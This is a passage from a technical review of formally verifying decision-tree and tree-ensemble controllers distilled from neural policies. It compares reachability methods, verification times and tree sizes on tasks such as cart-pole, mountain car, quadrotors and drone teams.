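So it is unclear in general whether the network or the tree is easier to verify. For one quadrotor controller, earlier researchers had to divide the set of starting states into 16 parts to keep the analysis of the network precise enough. Schilling and colleagues verified a tree distilled from that network without dividing the set. The two analyses used different tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness. The quadrotor's commands also switch between extreme values, so the network's output probably jumps too, as any controller's does on standard cart-pole.

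Jumps also aren't necessary for the worst case, because Bazille and colleagues' hardness proofs use only continuous systems.

### What over-approximation costs

A box usually doesn't stay a box after one step. If a step rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and repeating this ten times multiplies the area by 1,024. This accumulation of excess area is called the wrapping effect. The extra states can only make the verifier too cautious, so a "safe" verdict is still a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

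Real control steps are short and distort boxes much less. On cart-pole, König and colleagues found that the median excess per step was at most 0.02% of the box's width in every dimension. If every step added 0.02%, a box would be only about 4% too wide after 200 steps.

The extra splits do more harm. A box that is slightly too wide may extend into a neighbouring leaf, even though the system never reaches the overlap. The method cuts off the overlapping part, applies the other leaf's action to it and tracks it separately from then on. That part may then split further or reach the unsafe set.

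Dividing the starting set helps, because a smaller box is more likely to lie entirely on one side of a boundary. For 18 cart-pole trees, König and colleagues took the part of the starting set that led to the first violation and divided it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the original box had failed. Halving a box along every variable produces 16 boxes when there are four variables, but 131,072 when there are 17.

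Zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes whose sides may slope, can also reduce the error. They stay exact when the dynamics are linear. Cutting one along an axis-aligned boundary generally leaves a piece that is not a zonotope, so the method has to approximate that piece. König and colleagues use boxes when the tree's splits cause most of the trouble and zonotopes when the dynamics strongly link the variables.

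### Merging boxes and proving safety forever

König and colleagues reduce the number of boxes by discarding any box that lies inside another box with the same action. This loses no precision, but boxes that only partly overlap remain separate.

Merging several boxes into one larger box saves much more work. If a method never keeps more than 1,000 boxes, its work grows only in proportion to the horizon. However, the larger box may contain states that the loop never enters. In cart-pole, the pole may be safe when it leans left while turning right, or leans right while turning left. A single box around both sets of states also contains states where the pole leans right and is turning further right, so it may be about to fall. König and colleagues therefore never merge boxes in this way.

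In the one-variable system, merging is enough to prove safety for all future steps. All the pieces lie in [−0.75, 0.75], so we can replace them with that one interval. The next step maps the part at or above zero to [−0.75, 0.375] and the part below zero to [−0.375, 0.75]. Both results lie inside the merged interval, so the state can never leave it. This proof needs only two pieces, while propagation without merging would need more than 10³⁴ to cover 200 steps.

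Such a set is a fixpoint, because propagating it produces no new states. If a verifier finds one, the horizon no longer matters, even though the general problem is undecidable without a time limit. Schilling and colleagues check for a fixpoint after each cut, when their sets are boxes, which are easy to compare. For a three-leaf cart-pole tree, they found one in the angle and angular velocity, which proves that the pole stays up forever. The tree ignores the cart's position and velocity, and the fixpoint doesn't cover them, so the cart could still run off the track.

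## Measured verification runs: tree size, program size and horizon

The worst case is a poor guide to how long a verifier needs for the trees that distillation produces. Published measurements help, but most cover systems with only two to six state variables, and few of the trees have more than about a hundred leaves.

In the table, the first three rows come from Bastani and colleagues, the next five from Schilling and colleagues, and the following two from König and colleagues. The drone rows come from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. The studies used different computers, from a laptop to a data-centre graphics card, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

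| System | State variables | Leaves | Horizon | Property | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 5 | 16 | unlimited | paddle never misses | under 5 s | proved after a repair |
| Cart-pole, linear approximation | 4 | 2 | 10 steps | pole stays up | 1.5 s | proved |
| Cart-pole, polynomial approximation | 4 | 2, linear | unlimited | state settles at the target | 3.9 s | proved near the target |
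| Cart-pole, continuous time | 4 | 3 | unlimited | pole stays up | 15 s | proved |
| Acrobot | 4 | 4 | one swing-up | tip reaches a set height | 101 s | proved |
| Acrobot | 4 | 5 | one swing-up | tip reaches a set height | 113 s | proved |
| Mountain car | 2 | 5 | 132 steps | car reaches the top | 7 s | proved |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 89 | 30 steps | stays in a corridor and reaches its end | 84 s | proved |
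| Cart-pole | 4 | up to 128 | 200 steps | pole and cart stay within limits | about 180 s | no full proof |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 2 | up to 128 | 200 steps | car reaches the top | about 23 s | proved in 53 of 60 runs, after retraining |
| Five drones on a grid | 14 observed per drone | about 1,800 per drone | 200 steps | 18 properties with probabilities | 52 min | 16 hold |
| Seven drones on a grid | 14 observed per drone | about 1,800 per drone | 200 steps | the same 18 | 3 h 46 min | all safety limits hold |

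A guarantee over an unlimited horizon can come from checking finitely many steps. For toy Pong, the solver checked 40 steps, by which time the ball is moving up again and the argument repeats. The continuous-time cart-pole proof follows the system for 25 control periods, after which no new angles or angular velocities appear.

Except on mountain car, Schilling and colleagues also check what happens between control steps. Their quadrotor could leave its corridor and return before the next step, and a verifier that checks only the steps would miss it. Bastani and colleagues' stability proof in the third row also treats time as continuous. The other proofs in the table assume a system that moves in discrete steps, so they don't cover what a real machine does between steps.

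The starting set matters as much as the horizon. According to König and colleagues, the mountain-car proof in the seventh row and a comparable proof for a neural controller cover only 15% to 30% of the standard task's starting positions.

### Tree size and running time

The number of leaves in a tree is a poor predictor of verification time across tasks. The quadrotor's tree has about 20 times as many leaves as the acrobot's, but its proof took less time according to the averages in the table. Schilling and colleagues give 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor in their text, which would mean its proof took about three and a half times as long as the acrobot's, still far less than the 20-fold difference in leaves. The acrobot, a two-link arm that swings itself up, has strongly nonlinear dynamics. Much of the effort in such a proof goes into following the system accurately, which depends little on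 the tree.

Isolating the effect of tree size requires runs on one task with trees of different sizes, and there are very few. Bastani and colleagues timed their robustness check, which finds the smallest change to the inputs at a single state that would change the action, on two Atari Pong trees. The check took just under 3 seconds with 385 leaves and 36 to 40 seconds with 3,984, so the time grew slightly faster than the number of leaves.

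These times depend on the implementation. Bastani and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem for every leaf with a different action, while Chen and colleagues' method needs only one pass through the tree and should take a fraction of a second for either of these. Either way, the check covers a single decision, without a closed loop.

In the drone study's closed-loop comparison, raising the depth limit from 15 to 20 gave the trees 2.3 times as many leaves, and verification took 71% longer. For five drones, the time rose from 52 minutes to about an hour and a half. Verification time did not explode, but the smaller trees were still the better choice because the larger ones gained very little fidelity.

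König and colleagues write that larger trees fragment the reachable set more, which must be true in general, but neither they nor Schilling and colleagues measured this effect across a range of tree sizes.

Verification time often depends more on the verifier than on the tree. On mountain car, Chang and colleagues encoded all the steps of a three-leaf tree in one formula, and their solver took more than 60,000 seconds once the horizon exceeded 64 steps. In another study, set propagation handled 132 steps of a five-leaf tree in seconds. The two studies used different controllers and starting sets, but those differences would need to have an enormous effect to explain the gap.

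For a cleaner comparison, Schilling and colleagues gave their own cart-pole tree to a general reachability tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. It analysed the first four of the 25 control periods in 22 seconds. In the fifth, the reachable set crossed a boundary between leaves for the first time, and the tool got stuck. Their own method finishes because it follows only the branches that the current set can take and does not split a set when all the leaves that set touches have the same action.

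### Cart-pole for 200 steps

A proof for ten steps of cart-pole covers a fifth of a second. König and colleagues tried to cover 200 steps, or four seconds, starting from every state in which all four variables lie between −0.05 and 0.05. They began with six trees, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, which trains trees on reward without a teacher. Each tree earned a return of at least 490 out of 500.

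All six passed the first ten steps. None passed all 200, and for one of them the proof broke down after 27.

A failed proof can be a false alarm, because the propagated boxes are slightly too large. But König and colleagues simulated 100 million random starts and found that two of the VIPER trees that failed verification really do fail before step 200 in some episodes. One of them failed from only 12 of those starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a one in 8,000 chance of catching a failure in that tree, which is a good argument for verification.

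They also checked 18 other VIPER trees, bringing the total to 21, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves. None was provably safe for 200 steps, and 20 of the 21 failed in simulation. So for nearly all of these trees, a limitation of the verifier doesn't explain the missing proof. Most of the trees also had returns below 490, which suggests that they were mediocre controllers.

König and colleagues then used the verifier's failures to improve SYMPOL trees of depth 7:

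1. Propagate boxes from the starting set until one of them leaves the safe region.
2. Trace that box back ten steps, to a region from which the tree might still have avoided the failure.
3. Retrain the tree on reward for 100,000 steps, with half of the episodes starting in such regions.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before.
5. Repeat, up to 11 times.

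The proofs covered an average of 63.8 steps before retraining and at least 92.7 afterwards. The same loop without the traced-back regions reached 85.2, and it needed ten rounds to match the full method's result after two. As the proofs got longer, the average return fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues think the likely reason is that retraining episodes stop at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps.

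The average of 63.8 steps before retraining covers only trees for which the verifier found a possible violation. König and colleagues left out 13 training seeds for which it found none before running out of memory, presumably because the method needs a violation to learn from. After retraining, the main limit was the verifier's memory, which ran out and ended 40 of the 48 runs. A safer tree avoids violations for longer, so the verifier has to follow its boxes for more steps, and they keep splitting.

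Suppose the memory holds a billion boxes and is full at step 93. If the number of boxes grew at a steady rate, each box split into roughly 1.25 pieces per step on average. Doubling the memory would then add only about three steps, and reaching step 200 would take about 20 billion times as much memory. This is a rough estimate, since real growth is surely less regular, but no computer will close a gap that large. The verifier has to merge boxes, find a set that the loop never leaves, or work with trees whose boundaries the reachable set seldom crosses.

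### Why mountain car was easier

On mountain car with continuous force, a tree is safe if it reaches the top within 200 steps from every start. None of the 12 original trees was safe, and on average the verifier could prove that the car reaches the top in time for 55.7% of the starting range. The same loop gave a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs. Retraining also raised the return here, from 84 to 92.

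The verifier raised few false alarms on this task. König and colleagues simulated the parts of the starting range for which they had no proof, and 98.6% of those parts contained an episode that misses the goal.

Mountain car has two state variables, and the car always starts at rest, so the starting set is just a range of positions. König and colleagues cut that range into 16,384 slices and verified each one separately, which keeps every set small. Cutting cart-pole's starting box equally finely along all four variables would produce about 7 × 10¹⁶ pieces. In mountain car, they can also drop a set once all of it has reached the goal, whereas a balancing task never ends early. This comparison also changes the task, the kind of action and the shape of the sets, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the number of variables.

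### Teams of drones

The drone trees are the largest in the table, and their closed loop covers 200 steps. This is possible because the grid limits positions, velocities and messages to a small enough set of values that the verifier can list the reachable states one by one, without boxes that split. The verifier is PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability of an event such as a collision.

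Two drones together have about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ conceivable combinations of position, velocity, message and stored history. According to Farooq and Iqbal, only about 160,000 are reachable, because a drone moves at most one cell per step and most of the model is deterministic.

Larger teams would still have far too many joint states, so for collisions Farooq and Iqbal examine one pair of drones at a time and add up the probabilities for all pairs. The sum may overstate the team's collision risk but cannot understate it, provided the probability for each pair is correct.

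| Drones | Pairs | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 min | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 | 52 min | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 21 | 3 h 46 min | 12.4 GB |

Verification time grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones, more slowly than the number of joint states. At that rate, ten drones would take around 11 hours. Accuracy also becomes a problem at about that number. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and Farooq and Iqbal estimate that the summed collision probability would be about 1.35%, above the permitted 1%, even if every pair is safe.

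These results are weaker than the proofs for Pong or the quadrotor. Each drone in a pair also reacts to the rest of the team, which the model describes with statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. The model also lets each drone deviate from its tree at random, with a probability (6% on average) based on how mixed the leaf's data were. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that the resulting probabilities are safe upper limits. For three drones, they could check the method against the complete joint model, and the two collision probabilities were close, at 0.12% and 0.10%. They expect a version with guaranteed limits to take two to three times as long.

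The teacher's messages also affected verification time. Verification took 52 minutes for teams that exchange codes and about three hours for teams that exchange lists of continuous numbers, even though the method first converted those lists into 128 codes of its own. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the difference to fidelity, which was lower for the continuous messages. The trees may also have had different shapes, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

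### Ensembles of trees

An ensemble has far more combinations of leaves than a single tree has leaves. Jain and colleagues verified ensembles with predicate abstraction, which groups states by the conditions they satisfy. Their tasks include a stacking puzzle called Blocksworld and a logistics problem from Airbus, in which parts arrive by plane in the wrong order and the controller must never fill every storage rack.

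Abstraction can make verification time almost independent of the horizon. In one task, a robot with distance sensors starts *K* steps away from an obstacle and must not drive into it. For one safe network and the ensembles distilled from it, verification time stayed constant as *K* grew, because the method found a short reason why the robot never hits the obstacle that holds at any distance. For a second network, which does hit the obstacle, the time grew with *K*.

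Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, use the same tasks, except for the robot, with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests one bit of the state at a time, like a tree, but it stores identical branches only once, so a small diagram can represent a huge set of states. The search works as follows:

1. Build a diagram of all the starting states.
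2. If it contains an unsafe state, stop, because the controller is unsafe. Otherwise remove the states that have reached the goal.
3. For each action, work out in which of the remaining states the ensemble chooses it.
4. Compute where those states go next, and return to step 2 with the result.
5. When a round produces the same set of states as the one before, the controller is safe at any horizon.

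Step 3 requires the most computation. It can either use a description of the whole ensemble, prepared once at the start, or compute the ensemble's choices in each round for only the states the search has reached. The table gives running times in seconds. "Failed" means the run exceeded 12 hours or 4 GB of memory, and "costs" means the controller also receives the cost of each action as input.

| Task | Trees | Maximum depth | Rounds | Predicate abstraction | Diagrams, prepared once (best variant) | Diagrams, reached states only |
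|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs | 20 | 4 | 165 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 blocks | 20 | 8 | 80 | 58 | 475 | 8 |
| 6 blocks, costs | 20 | 8 | 80 | 3,153 | failed | 138 |
| 6 blocks, costs | 10 | 10 | 80 | 2,118 | 430 | 12 |
| 8 blocks | 30 | 8 | 79 | 12,140 | failed | 1,459 |
| 8 blocks | 30 | 15 | 74 | failed | 4,339 | failed |
| 8 blocks, costs | 20 | 8 | – | failed | failed | failed |
| Aircraft parts | 20 | 6 | 17 | 26 | failed | 4 |

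The number of rounds hardly matters in these tasks. The smallest puzzle takes the most rounds and finishes in seconds.

Extra inputs slow verification considerably. The second and third rows have the same puzzle, number of trees, depth limit and number of rounds, but adding the costs as inputs made verification 17 times slower with the best method and 54 times slower with predicate abstraction. With eight blocks, no method could verify 20 trees that had the costs as inputs, while 30 trees of the same depth without them took 24 minutes. The ensembles also differ in what they learned, so the inputs may not explain the whole difference. The comparison between the two rows is still one of the few that keep the nominal size fixed while the number of inputs changes.

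Restricting verification to reached states usually helps. With ten trees on six blocks, it cut the time from 430 seconds to 12, because most of the ensemble's leaf combinations never occur in the closed loop and the verifier can ignore them. However, it failed on two of the three ensembles with a maximum depth of 15, while a description prepared once succeeded on both. Of the 30 ensembles in Schubert and Höller's set, the reached-states version verified 27 and predicate abstraction verified 26. One ensemble could not be verified by any method, but the search ruled out unsafe paths of up to 28 steps.

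These results don't carry over directly to a running robot, because the diagrams require integer state variables in a fixed range. A robot's joint angles would first have to be rounded, and a sound proof would have to account for the rounding.

### What this means for programs

A program without loops or memory is equivalent to a tree, so the measurements for trees apply to it. Verma and colleagues proved bounds on the steering and acceleration commands of their racing program. These proofs require one pass through the program and no model of the car's motion.

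Memory adds state variables to a closed-loop proof. The racing program shown earlier uses the sum of its last five errors, so a verifier has to track at least four past errors as well as the car's state. A tree that reads only the current state doesn't need these extra variables, even if it is much longer than the program. Line count may therefore be an even worse guide to verification time than leaf count.

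The drone trees have the same problem on a small scale. Some of their features depend on past rewards and actions, but fewer than 5% of the tests use them. Leaving these features out would simplify the model and might reduce fidelity only slightly, though Farooq and Iqbal didn't try it.

### Trees against networks

The case for distillation rests on trees being easier to verify than networks. In the best-known measurement, from 2018, Bastani and colleagues checked the robustness of a decision tree and a neural network that both played Pong. They checked the network with Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four game states, and was still running after an hour at a fifth. The tree took just under 3 seconds per state and gave a far more precise answer. The comparison is limited because the tree was not distilled from this network and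 Reluplex dates from 2017.

Verifying the quadrotor's neural teacher took between 10 and 59 minutes for each of the 16 parts of the starting set, so between 2 hours 40 minutes and nearly 16 hours in total. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree in minutes, though with a different tool.

Jain and colleagues provide the fairest test, because they used the same abstraction method for the ensembles and their neural teachers, with a specialised solver for each. The distilled ensembles nearly always earned about as much reward as their teachers, except on some of the aircraft-parts tasks. With one exception, they were also faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude, and some took seconds when the teacher's verification reached the 12-hour limit. When several ensembles earned the same reward, the team tended to pick a smaller one, which slightly favours the ensembles in this comparison.

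The specialised solver accounts for part of this advantage. When Jain and colleagues replaced it with general-purpose solvers, verification of the ensembles became at least ten times slower on all but the smallest Blocksworld tasks. A faster solver for networks could also narrow the gap. Reluplex dates from 2017, the tool behind the quadrotor's neural proof dates from 2019, and the network solver Jain and colleagues used first appeared in 2019. Tools for verifying neural controllers compete every year, so the best current ones could be faster.

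The advantage is much smaller when the tree computes exactly the same function as the network, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Much of the larger advantage elsewhere probably comes from the distilled tree being a simpler controller than its teacher.

That advantage can disappear when a task needs a large tree. On half-cheetah, Orfanos and Lelis's networks with six hidden neurons have at most 64 linear pieces, while Bastani and colleagues' tree has thousands of leaves. The small networks might well be easier to verify, but this is a guess because neither they nor the tree have a closed-loop proof.

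### Sizes and dimensions without a proof

Among these studies, the quadrotor has the most variables, six, of any system with a finished closed-loop proof for a single tree with a continuous state. Its tree has 89 leaves, the most in any such proof for a system with more than two variables. The thousand-leaf trees that passed a closed-loop check all control drones on a grid. Hopper, Walker2D and half-cheetah, where distillation loses the most return, have 11 to 17 variables, and their trees have hundreds or thousands of leaves. Bastani and colleagues report only the return of their half-cheetah tree. They had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could not have produced a closed-loop proof for a Pong tree of any size.

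Verification can also be difficult with fewer than 11 variables. Schilling and colleagues tried cart-pole with the pole hanging down at the start, so the controller has to swing it up first. The system still has four variables, but their first attempt at a proof failed.

For the running robots, the 1,000-step episodes alone would make plain box propagation impractical. To end with at most a billion boxes, each box could split into an average of no more than about 1.021 pieces per step, which means only about one box in 50 could split at each step. The rough estimate for cart-pole, which has far fewer variables, was one in four. A verifier would also need reliable bounds on the forces between the robot's feet and the ground, which change abruptly at every contact.

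A proof for a runner would probably have to work like the one for toy Pong, where the solver checks a single bounce and the argument repeats. It would need a set of states such that every stride that starts in the set also ends in it without a fall. The solver would then have to cover one stride instead of 1,000 steps. Bastani and colleagues suggest looking for such a set for cart-pole, and Schilling and colleagues found one for the pole's angle and angular velocity in their three-leaf proof. With the runner's 17 variables, finding the set may be harder than checking it.
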